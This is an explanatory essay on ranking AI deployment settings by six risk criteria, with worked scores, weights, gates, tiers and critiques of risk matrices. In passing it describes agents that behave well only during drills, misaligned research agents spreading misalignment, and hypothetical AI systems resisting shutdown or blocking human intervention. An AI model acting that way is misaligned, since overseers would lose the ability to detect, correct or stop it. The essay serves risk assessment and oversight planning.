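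The two scores use the same limits, so they are easy to compare. If they add up to more than 6, serious harm will usually come before correction, and if they add up to less than 6, correction will usually come first. For example, a gas leak that can kill someone within ten minutes scores 4 for speed. With nobody on duty until morning, the mill scores 3 for correction, and the total of 7 means that help would probably come too late. Adding a sensor and a night operator who is allowed to close the valve would lower the total to 6. Both times would then fall in the same range, and the scorer would have to compare the actual minutes.

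A total of 6 needs particular care when it combines a 1 for speed with a 5 for correction, because neither range has an upper limit. A misaligned model that loosens a safety test may do no serious harm for two years, but the harm could still come first if nobody would notice for three.

The score should reflect the team's response time when it is slowest, rather than its average. The intruders spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. If a team usually responds in ten minutes but takes six hours on Sundays, an attacker will choose a Sunday, so the setting should score 3.

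The best evidence comes from drills in which somebody plants a harmless fault without warning the people on duty. If they catch 15 out of 20, they probably miss about a quarter of similar faults. Even if they catch all 20, they could still be missing up to 14%, at 95% confidence. Planted faults are also probably easier to find than real ones, since whoever plants them has already thought of them. A misaligned agent might recognise a drill and behave well until it ended, so results for ordinary malfunctions should not lower the score for misalignment.

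## Combining the scores and testing the ranking

Most settings score high on some criteria and low on others, so scorers have to combine each setting's six scores to rank the settings. There are several ways to do this, and the choice of method can affect which setting comes first, so it is worth trying each method on the same example.

### Six settings

The example compares six invented settings that all use current models:

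- *Archive:* a system transcribes a ministry's old public records, and a clerk compares each batch with the scans within the hour.
- *Drone swarm:* armed drones choose their own targets while an enemy jams their radio links.
- *Nuclear warning:* a system helps officers judge whether missiles are on their way, but people decide how to respond.
- *Power grid:* an agent decides which power stations supply a region, with operators on duty.
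- *Research agents:* agents write and run experiments at a leading AI developer, but can't reach the files of its best models.
- *Assistant:* a consumer product with millions of users can send messages and make payments for them.

On every criterion, 5 is the worst score.

| Setting | Severity | Reversibility | Speed | Breadth and correlation | Adversarial pressure | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
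| Archive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Drone swarm | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Nuclear warning | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Power grid | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Research agents | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Assistant | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The archive is the easy case because someone can reread the scan if the system garbles a page. The archive scores 2 for correction because of the clerk's checks.

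A drone that picks the wrong target might kill several people within seconds, and the other drones run the same software and could make the same mistake. Jamming prevents operators from recalling the drones, so the failure could last for hours. The severity score of 3 leaves out any retaliation by the opposing army. In 2025, Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND imagined a worse outcome in one of the scenarios that Stix and colleagues priced. In that scenario, an AI system misinterprets Chinese manoeuvres and launches jamming drones, China responds, and both sides mobilise AI-directed systems until skirmishes are common.

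A false nuclear warning could lead to a launch within the hour. The example has only one warning system, so it scores 1 for breadth, and the deaths from a war count under severity. A rival state could attack the system but has little reason to provoke a launch against itself, so adversarial pressure scores 4, not 5. Correction scores a cautious 3. In 1980, commanders recognised a false alarm just before the president heard of it, but officers might need hours to find out why an AI system keeps reporting missiles.

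The grid agent could black out a region in winter within minutes, and replacing damaged equipment might take months. Operators can override the agent within the hour. The reversibility score of 3 covers only the power supply, so a scorer who expected people to die of cold would give a 5.

Misaligned research agents could pass their misalignment on to the models they help build. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) describes ways this could lead to loss of control. The map applies only to agents that are highly capable, misaligned and inclined to scheme, though it doesn't assume that they carry out every step perfectly or unnoticed. Most of these conditions affect how likely the failure is, so they don't justify lowering its severity. The developer could withdraw a corrupted model but couldn't undo everything it had done for customers, and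 customers could switch to a rival's model. The last score is based on OpenAI's agents, which exchanged messages from May to July before the company stopped the exchange. The score of 3 for adversarial pressure applies only if the agents can't access the best models' files, since that access would attract foreign intelligence services and raise the score to 5.

If a company let the assistant make payments, the assistant could send more than $10 million to the wrong accounts, but the bank could probably recall much of the money. A faulty update could reach users in many countries on the same day, but its developer could probably withdraw it within a day. Slower harm would be harder to correct. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux warns that people could lose their agency, the capacity to set and pursue their own aims, without any clear moment when it happens. The loss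 might even feel like a convenience. For that failure, the assistant would score 1 for speed and 5 for correction.

### What dominance can settle

One setting dominates another if it scores at least as badly on every criterion and worse on at least one. All five other settings dominate the archive, so the archive comes last no matter how we weight the criteria.

The six settings form 15 pairs, and dominance determines the order only in the five that include the archive. In the other ten, each setting is worse than the other on at least one factor. For example, the nuclear warning system would dominate the power grid if it didn't score so low for breadth, and the research agents would dominate the grid if their harm came faster.

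Even the archive's result depends on the clerk checking the transcriptions. If nobody did, a garbled page could go unnoticed for years, the archive would score 5 for correction, and only the research agents would dominate it. Slow correction hardly matters when there is so little harm to correct, but in a dominance comparison it counts as much as any other bad score.

Dominance can also give the wrong ranking when a scale is too coarse. If the drone swarm could start a regional war, its severity would rise to 5. The swarm would then dominate the nuclear warning system, because the two would tie on severity and reversibility and the swarm would score at least as badly on everything else. But a nuclear war could be far worse than a regional one. Adding the scope to each 5, such as "5, local" or "5, global", would break the tie.

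### Choosing weights

A weighted total is the sum of the scores, each multiplied by a weight that reflects the importance of its criterion. The next table compares three sets of weights.

| Setting | All weights equal | Breadth and correction count double | Severity and reversibility count triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone swarm | 24 | 30 | 40 |
| Research agents | 23 | 32 | 41 |
| Nuclear warning | 22 | 26 | 42 |
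| Assistant | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Power grid | 19 | 24 | 33 |
| Archive | 7 | 10 | 11 |

Each set of weights puts a different setting first. The drone swarm leads if all criteria count equally, the research agents lead if breadth and correction count double, and the nuclear warning system leads if severity and reversibility count triple.

All three are defensible. Someone with no view about which criterion matters most might start with equal weights. A technology company whose products share one model might worry most about failures that spread widely and go unnoticed. A defence ministry might care most about deaths, which are irreversible.

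If breadth counts five times, the assistant comes first with 40 points, one more than the research agents. The power grid comes first if severity has a weight of 11, speed 10, breadth 6 and the other criteria zero. It then gets 102 points, while the swarm and the nuclear warning system get 101 each. Those weights would be hard to justify, but they show that any of the five settings could come first.

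Asking people which of two specific improvements they would prefer is a better way to choose weights than asking how important reversibility is "in general", because the answer to the general question depends on how far apart the levels are. For example, they could choose between lowering the assistant's breadth from 5 to 4, so that a failure affects a region and not a whole country, and lowering its severity from 3 to 2, so that the loss at one site stays below $10 million. If they prefer the first, breadth should have the larger weight, at least for that part of the scale. If they stop preferring it once the second improvement becomes two levels, breadth should count about twice as much as severity.

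People will still give different answers, and more data about the AI systems wouldn't settle the disagreement. An insurer may care most about how many claims arrive at once, while a patient's family may care about one death more than about thousands of cancelled appointments.

### Using a gate

A gate puts a setting in the top tier based on one or two criteria, whatever its other scores. A gate for settings that score 5 on both severity and reversibility selects only the nuclear warning system. The system's score of 1 for breadth then no longer lowers its rank, which seems right, because one system would be enough to start a nuclear war.

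Stix and colleagues argue that people should rule out a few deployments whatever the benefits and safeguards, such as giving an AI system direct control of nuclear weapons. That example doesn't cover the warning system, because people would still decide whether to launch.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that Presidents Biden and Xi easily agreed not to give AI the launch decision because leaders would never have considered doing so. The public would be outraged, and authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to hand over important decisions. If this is right, a ban on direct control mostly forbids something nobody wants to do, and a gate that also covers warning systems would be more useful. A president who would never let an AI system launch missiles might still believe its warning, especially with less than ten minutes to decide. Officers who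 nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false report didn't know that a chatbot had helped write it.

A gate's main weakness is that a single point can decide whether a setting passes. The research agents score 5 for severity and 4 for reversibility, so they just miss this gate. Lowering it to 4 on both criteria would admit them but still exclude the drone swarm, which scores 3 for severity, and the power grid, which scores 3 for reversibility.

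Pan-generational harm, such as human extinction, needs a separate gate, which a setting passes only if somebody can explain step by step how its system could cause that harm. The nuclear warning system would probably pass. Stix and colleagues give one example of an existential catastrophe as a nuclear winter that leads to a long collapse of agriculture, and a false warning could plausibly start the war that causes it. The research agents' path to such harm is longer. Apollo Research describes how developers could lose control of the more capable systems their agents help to build, but somebody would still have to explain how that leads to pan-generational harm. The scenario *AI 2027* gives one account, in which an AI system releases a dozen biological weapons in 2030. A detailed story can still be implausible, so scorers should challenge each step before they pass a setting.

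### Why totals and products mislead

The six scales are ordinal, meaning their numbers show only an order. A severity of 4 is worse than a 2, but not twice as bad. Moving from level 1 to level 3 raises the loss from under $100,000 to at least $10 million, and moving from 3 to 5 raises it above $1 billion. Each move adds two points to the total.

Any increasing set of numbers would preserve the order of the levels, so a scorer could replace 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with 1, 4, 5, 8 and 9, perhaps because the second and third levels seem close together. With equal weights, the research agents would then lead the drone swarm by 43 to 42, even though nobody had changed their mind about any setting.

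Different kinds of failure can also produce the same total. The assistant gets 20 points if a faulty update does serious harm within a day and its developer withdraws it about as quickly. If the other scores stay the same, it also gets 20 points for a slow loss of agency that nobody notices for years.

Multiplying ordinal scores is usually worse than adding them. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways a product can fail and rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and how hard it is to detect. Traditionally, they multiplied the three ratings to decide what to fix first. A failure that could kill someone, but is rare and fairly easy to detect, might get 10 × 2 × 3 = 60. A minor nuisance that is more common and harder to detect might get 3 × 5 × 5 = 75, so it would be fixed first.

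The car industry has moved away from this method. In 2019, the American and German industry groups AIAG and VDA published a joint handbook that replaced the product of the three ratings with a table. Engineers look up the ratings in the table to find whether the priority for action is high, medium or low, and severity influences the result most.

Multiplying the scores for the six settings gives 3,375 for the drone swarm, 2,400 for the research agents and 1,200 for the nuclear warning system. Raising the nuclear system's breadth score from 1 to 2 would double its product, tying it with the research agents. Raising its speed score from 4 to 5 would increase the product by only a quarter. There is no reason for the first step up a scale to matter so much more than the last.

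Adding the scores is partly justified. Harm is roughly the rate of damage multiplied by how long it lasts. Each step on the severity scale multiplies the loss by 10 to 100, and each step on the two time scales multiplies the time by 24 to 60, so adding the scores is a crude way to multiply the underlying quantities. This reasoning doesn't apply to reversibility or adversarial pressure, whose levels don't represent multiples. It is still a reason to add the scores rather than multiply them if a single number is needed.

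### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Many organisations combine only two ratings, in a table with the frequency of a hazard on one side and its severity on the other. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, notes that people use such tables in fields as different as terrorism and highway construction. Standards such as an earlier edition of MIL-STD-882 encouraged this, but little research had by then tested whether the tables improve decisions.

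The risk consultant Talbot (2018) lists the limitations that Cox found in risk matrices. A matrix can rarely be used to identify, correctly and unambiguously, the worse of two randomly chosen hazards. It can also give the same rating to hazards that differ greatly in size.

A matrix may even put two hazards in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls this risk inversion and illustrates it with Cox's example of two fuel leaks. Suppose one AI agent has a 0.9% chance a year of losing $90 million, and another has a 1.1% chance of losing $11 million. The first agent's expected loss is $810,000 a year, nearly seven times the second's $121,000. But if the matrix treats 1% as the boundary between "unlikely" and "possible", and puts all losses from $10 million to $100 million in the same category, it ranks the second agent above the first.

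Cox's criticism concerns frequency and severity. The six criteria leave out frequency, but they have the same problem with boundaries. A gas leak that kills someone after 59 minutes scores 4 for speed, the same as one that kills in two minutes, but one that takes 61 minutes scores 3. A ranking with six criteria has more of these boundaries than a matrix with two. The weights are another source of error, and Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) points out that both scores and weights can be highly subjective.

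Talbot nevertheless defends risk matrices, arguing that they make priorities more consistent, keep a workshop on track and focus managers on the highest risks, although inexperienced or biased people can produce misleading ratings with them. This seems a fair defence of using scores to organise a discussion, but it doesn't show that a setting with 24 points is more dangerous than one with 23.

### Harm estimates with ranges

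Scorers can avoid some of these problems by estimating the harm in deaths or dollars, for instance from the rate of damage and the correction time. They should give low, central and high estimates for each setting. One setting clearly ranks above another if its low estimate is above the other's high estimate, but if the ranges overlap, the estimates don't settle the order.

Three of the scenarios by Kalra and Boudreaux show how wide the ranges can be. Stix and colleagues estimated the damage from each.

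| Scenario | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems impose blackouts | $0.8 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $3.7 trillion |
| AI-directed forces draw the United States and China into conflict | $1 trillion | $5.5 trillion | $10 trillion |
| A security AI locks people out of critical systems | $1.3 trillion | $13.3 trillion | $25.4 trillion |

The ranges for all three failures include $1.3 trillion to $3.7 trillion, so the clear order of the central estimates may not hold. The security AI failure could be the cheapest of the three, even though its central estimate is almost six times that of the blackouts.

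Much of the width of the range comes from which past events researchers choose for comparison. In the third scenario, an AI system that guards computer networks treats every attempt to shut it down as a threat, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. Stix and colleagues had no past event of this kind to compare, so they scaled up the damage from two hurricanes to the whole United States. Hurricane Maria caused damage equal to 87% of Puerto Rico's economic output, and the same share of US output gives the high estimate of $25.4 trillion. The low estimate comes from Hurricane Sandy, which struck New York and New Jersey.

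The true uncertainty is probably larger than these ranges, because they leave out some kinds of harm. Both figures for the conflict include trade disruption but not the direct costs of fighting, so the real damage might exceed even the high estimate.

Ranges take more work than scores from 1 to 5, but they make the uncertainty hard to overlook. Readers may think the difference between totals of 24 and 23 is meaningful, but few would if they saw two ranges that mostly overlap.

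### Changing the scores

The simplest way to test whether an uncertain score affects the ranking is to move each score up and down by one point. With equal weights, the drone swarm leads the research agents by one point. Lowering any of the swarm's six scores by a point produces a tie, and so does raising any of the research agents' four scores that are below 5. No single one-point change puts another setting alone in first place.

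The nuclear warning system's first place is more fragile when severity and reversibility count triple. It would lose first place outright if its own score for either criterion fell to 4, if the research agents' reversibility rose to 5, or if the swarm's severity rose to 4. The research agents' lead is more secure when breadth and correction count double, because a single change can at worst produce a tie.

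Several scores may be wrong at once. Suppose each score for the swarm and the research agents is equally likely to be right, a point too high or a point too low, independently of the others. With equal weights, and ignoring the limits of the scale, the swarm would stay ahead of the research agents about 57% of the time, tie with them 13% of the time and fall behind 30% of the time. The archive, 12 points behind the next setting, would almost never change rank.

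Scorers should also test the facts behind each row, because changing one of them can matter more than the choice of weights. The research agents score 3 for adversarial pressure only because they can't reach the files of the developer's best models. A developer might well grant that access to speed up its experiments. That would raise the score to 5 and put the research agents first under all three sets of weights, by 25 to 24, 34 to 30 and 43 to 42. If they could also send copies of the models outside, their reversibility score would also rise to 5 and they would pass the first gate.

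It helps to have at least three people score each setting separately before they discuss it. If their scores differ by a point, the median is probably good enough. A larger difference often means they are picturing different settings. If one person gives the research agents a 3 for adversarial pressure and another gives a 5, they may disagree about which files the agents can open. An engineer could answer that question in a minute, whereas averaging the scores to 4 would hide the disagreement and give the wrong score whoever is right.

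The scorers also need to be independent. If all three start from a draft by the same AI model, or have read the same report on a famous incident, they may agree because they share a mistake. The group should include someone who works with the system every day and someone with no stake in its approval.

Exercises can test scores that depend on what people would do. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues) reports on a series of exercises about a "robot insurgency". A grid operator could run a much smaller one, in which staff have to retake control of the grid from an agent that has stopped following orders. If they need three hours, the setting should score 3 for correction instead of 2.

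### Signs of a bad ranking

Double counting often happens when a scorer uses the same fact to justify two high scores. Suppose a scorer gives the assistant a 5 for severity because small losses to millions of users add up to more than $1 billion, and a 5 for breadth because it has millions of users. Its total rises from 20 to 22, the same as the nuclear warning system's, although nobody has found any new danger. To prevent this, severity should cover only the harm that one copy can do at one site.

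A row can also mix scores from separate failures. If the assistant got a 3 for speed from the faulty update and a 5 for correction from the slow loss of agency, its total would be 22, but no single failure would have both scores. The research agents' row has a milder form of this problem. Their 2 for speed fits agents that break out and attack other systems within weeks, but a corrupted successor might do no serious harm for years and should score 1. Giving each failure its own row would avoid this.

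It is also a bad sign if somebody chose the weights after seeing the totals. A manager who wants more money for the power grid could try different weights until the grid came first, then defend them as a focus on "severe, fast and widespread" harm. The simplest protection is to write down the weights and gates before anyone scores a setting, and to publish the results for at least one other reasonable set. Oddly precise weights, like the 11, 10 and 6 that put the grid first, are a reason for suspicion.

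Rankings also go wrong when scorers judge a whole sector by its most frightening scenario. In the blackout scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux, US utilities hand much of their control over the grid to AI systems that pursue the wrong goal. As the blackouts grow longer, people buy batteries, and the systems respond by restricting battery production. By 2028, some of them block human intervention entirely. A scorer who judged every grid agent by this scenario might give 5 each for severity, breadth and correction. That would raise the grid's total from 19 to 25 and move the grid from fifth place to first.

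The story may still be worth planning for, but it describes a different setting, in which many utilities use similar systems and operators have lost their override. It would be unfair to compare that setting with a drone swarm whose severity score leaves out retaliation. Scoring every setting on its worst story raises the swarm's severity to 5 and its total to 26, which puts it first again.

### Using tiers

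Tiers avoid some of the false precision of a numbered list. In this example, the nuclear warning system belongs in the top tier because it passes the gate. The drone swarm and the research agents also belong there, since each leads under one of the three sets of weights. The power grid and the assistant would form a middle tier. The assistant is ahead of the grid under two sets of weights and behind under the third, so there is little point in ranking one above the other. The archive is alone in the bottom tier.

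Each tier should have requirements that people agree on before they know which settings are in it. For example, a top-tier system might need an outside review and a recent drill before anyone can give it new tools or data. A middle-tier system might need a drill once a year, and a bottom-tier system only ordinary quality checks.

Scorers can also define tiers in words, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do with their warning levels. A top tier might cover systems that can kill people before anyone can intervene, or that can corrupt the tools people would use to find the failure. Such a description is easier to argue about than a total score of 22, because a critic can say which part is untrue.

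Some settings will still fall close to a boundary between tiers. If a blackout would kill people, for example, the grid's reversibility score rises to 5. With severity and reversibility counted triple, its total is then 39, one point below the swarm's. It is sensible to put such a setting in the higher tier until someone has looked at it more closely, since an unnecessary review usually does much less harm than a missing one.

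### The case against a single order

People often ask for a single ranking because they have a decision to make. A regulator with ten inspectors has to choose which sites to visit first, and a board may read only the top line of a report. A ranking based on stated weights is better than one based on the worries of whoever is most insistent.

But the three settings in the top tier need different remedies, and their order doesn't indicate which. The drone swarm needs limits that still work when operators lose contact, such as a small area outside which the drones can't fire. The research agents need monitoring they can't alter, because their failures can last for months. The nuclear warning system needs a second source of information that doesn't share its faults. Readers can see these differences in each setting's six scores but not in the totals of 24, 23 and 22.

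Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk management software, makes a similar criticism of risk matrices. It argues that people should spend less time debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 and more time mapping possible accidents and checking that the most important controls work. An hour of testing the drones' firing limits would probably prevent more harm than an hour of deciding whether the swarm ranks above the research agents.

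Even a correct ranking wouldn't show where to spend money. Suppose a government can pay for only one of two improvements that cost the same. It could reduce the average harm from a failure by $50 million at the power grid or by $20 million at the AI developer. If the two fail equally often, the grid is the better choice, although it is in a lower tier.

For most purposes, it is therefore better to publish each setting's six scores, the assumptions behind them and its tier. If a decision requires a single ranking, the decision-makers should choose the weights and explain their choice. A defence ministry and a technology company could then reasonably rank different settings first using the same scores.
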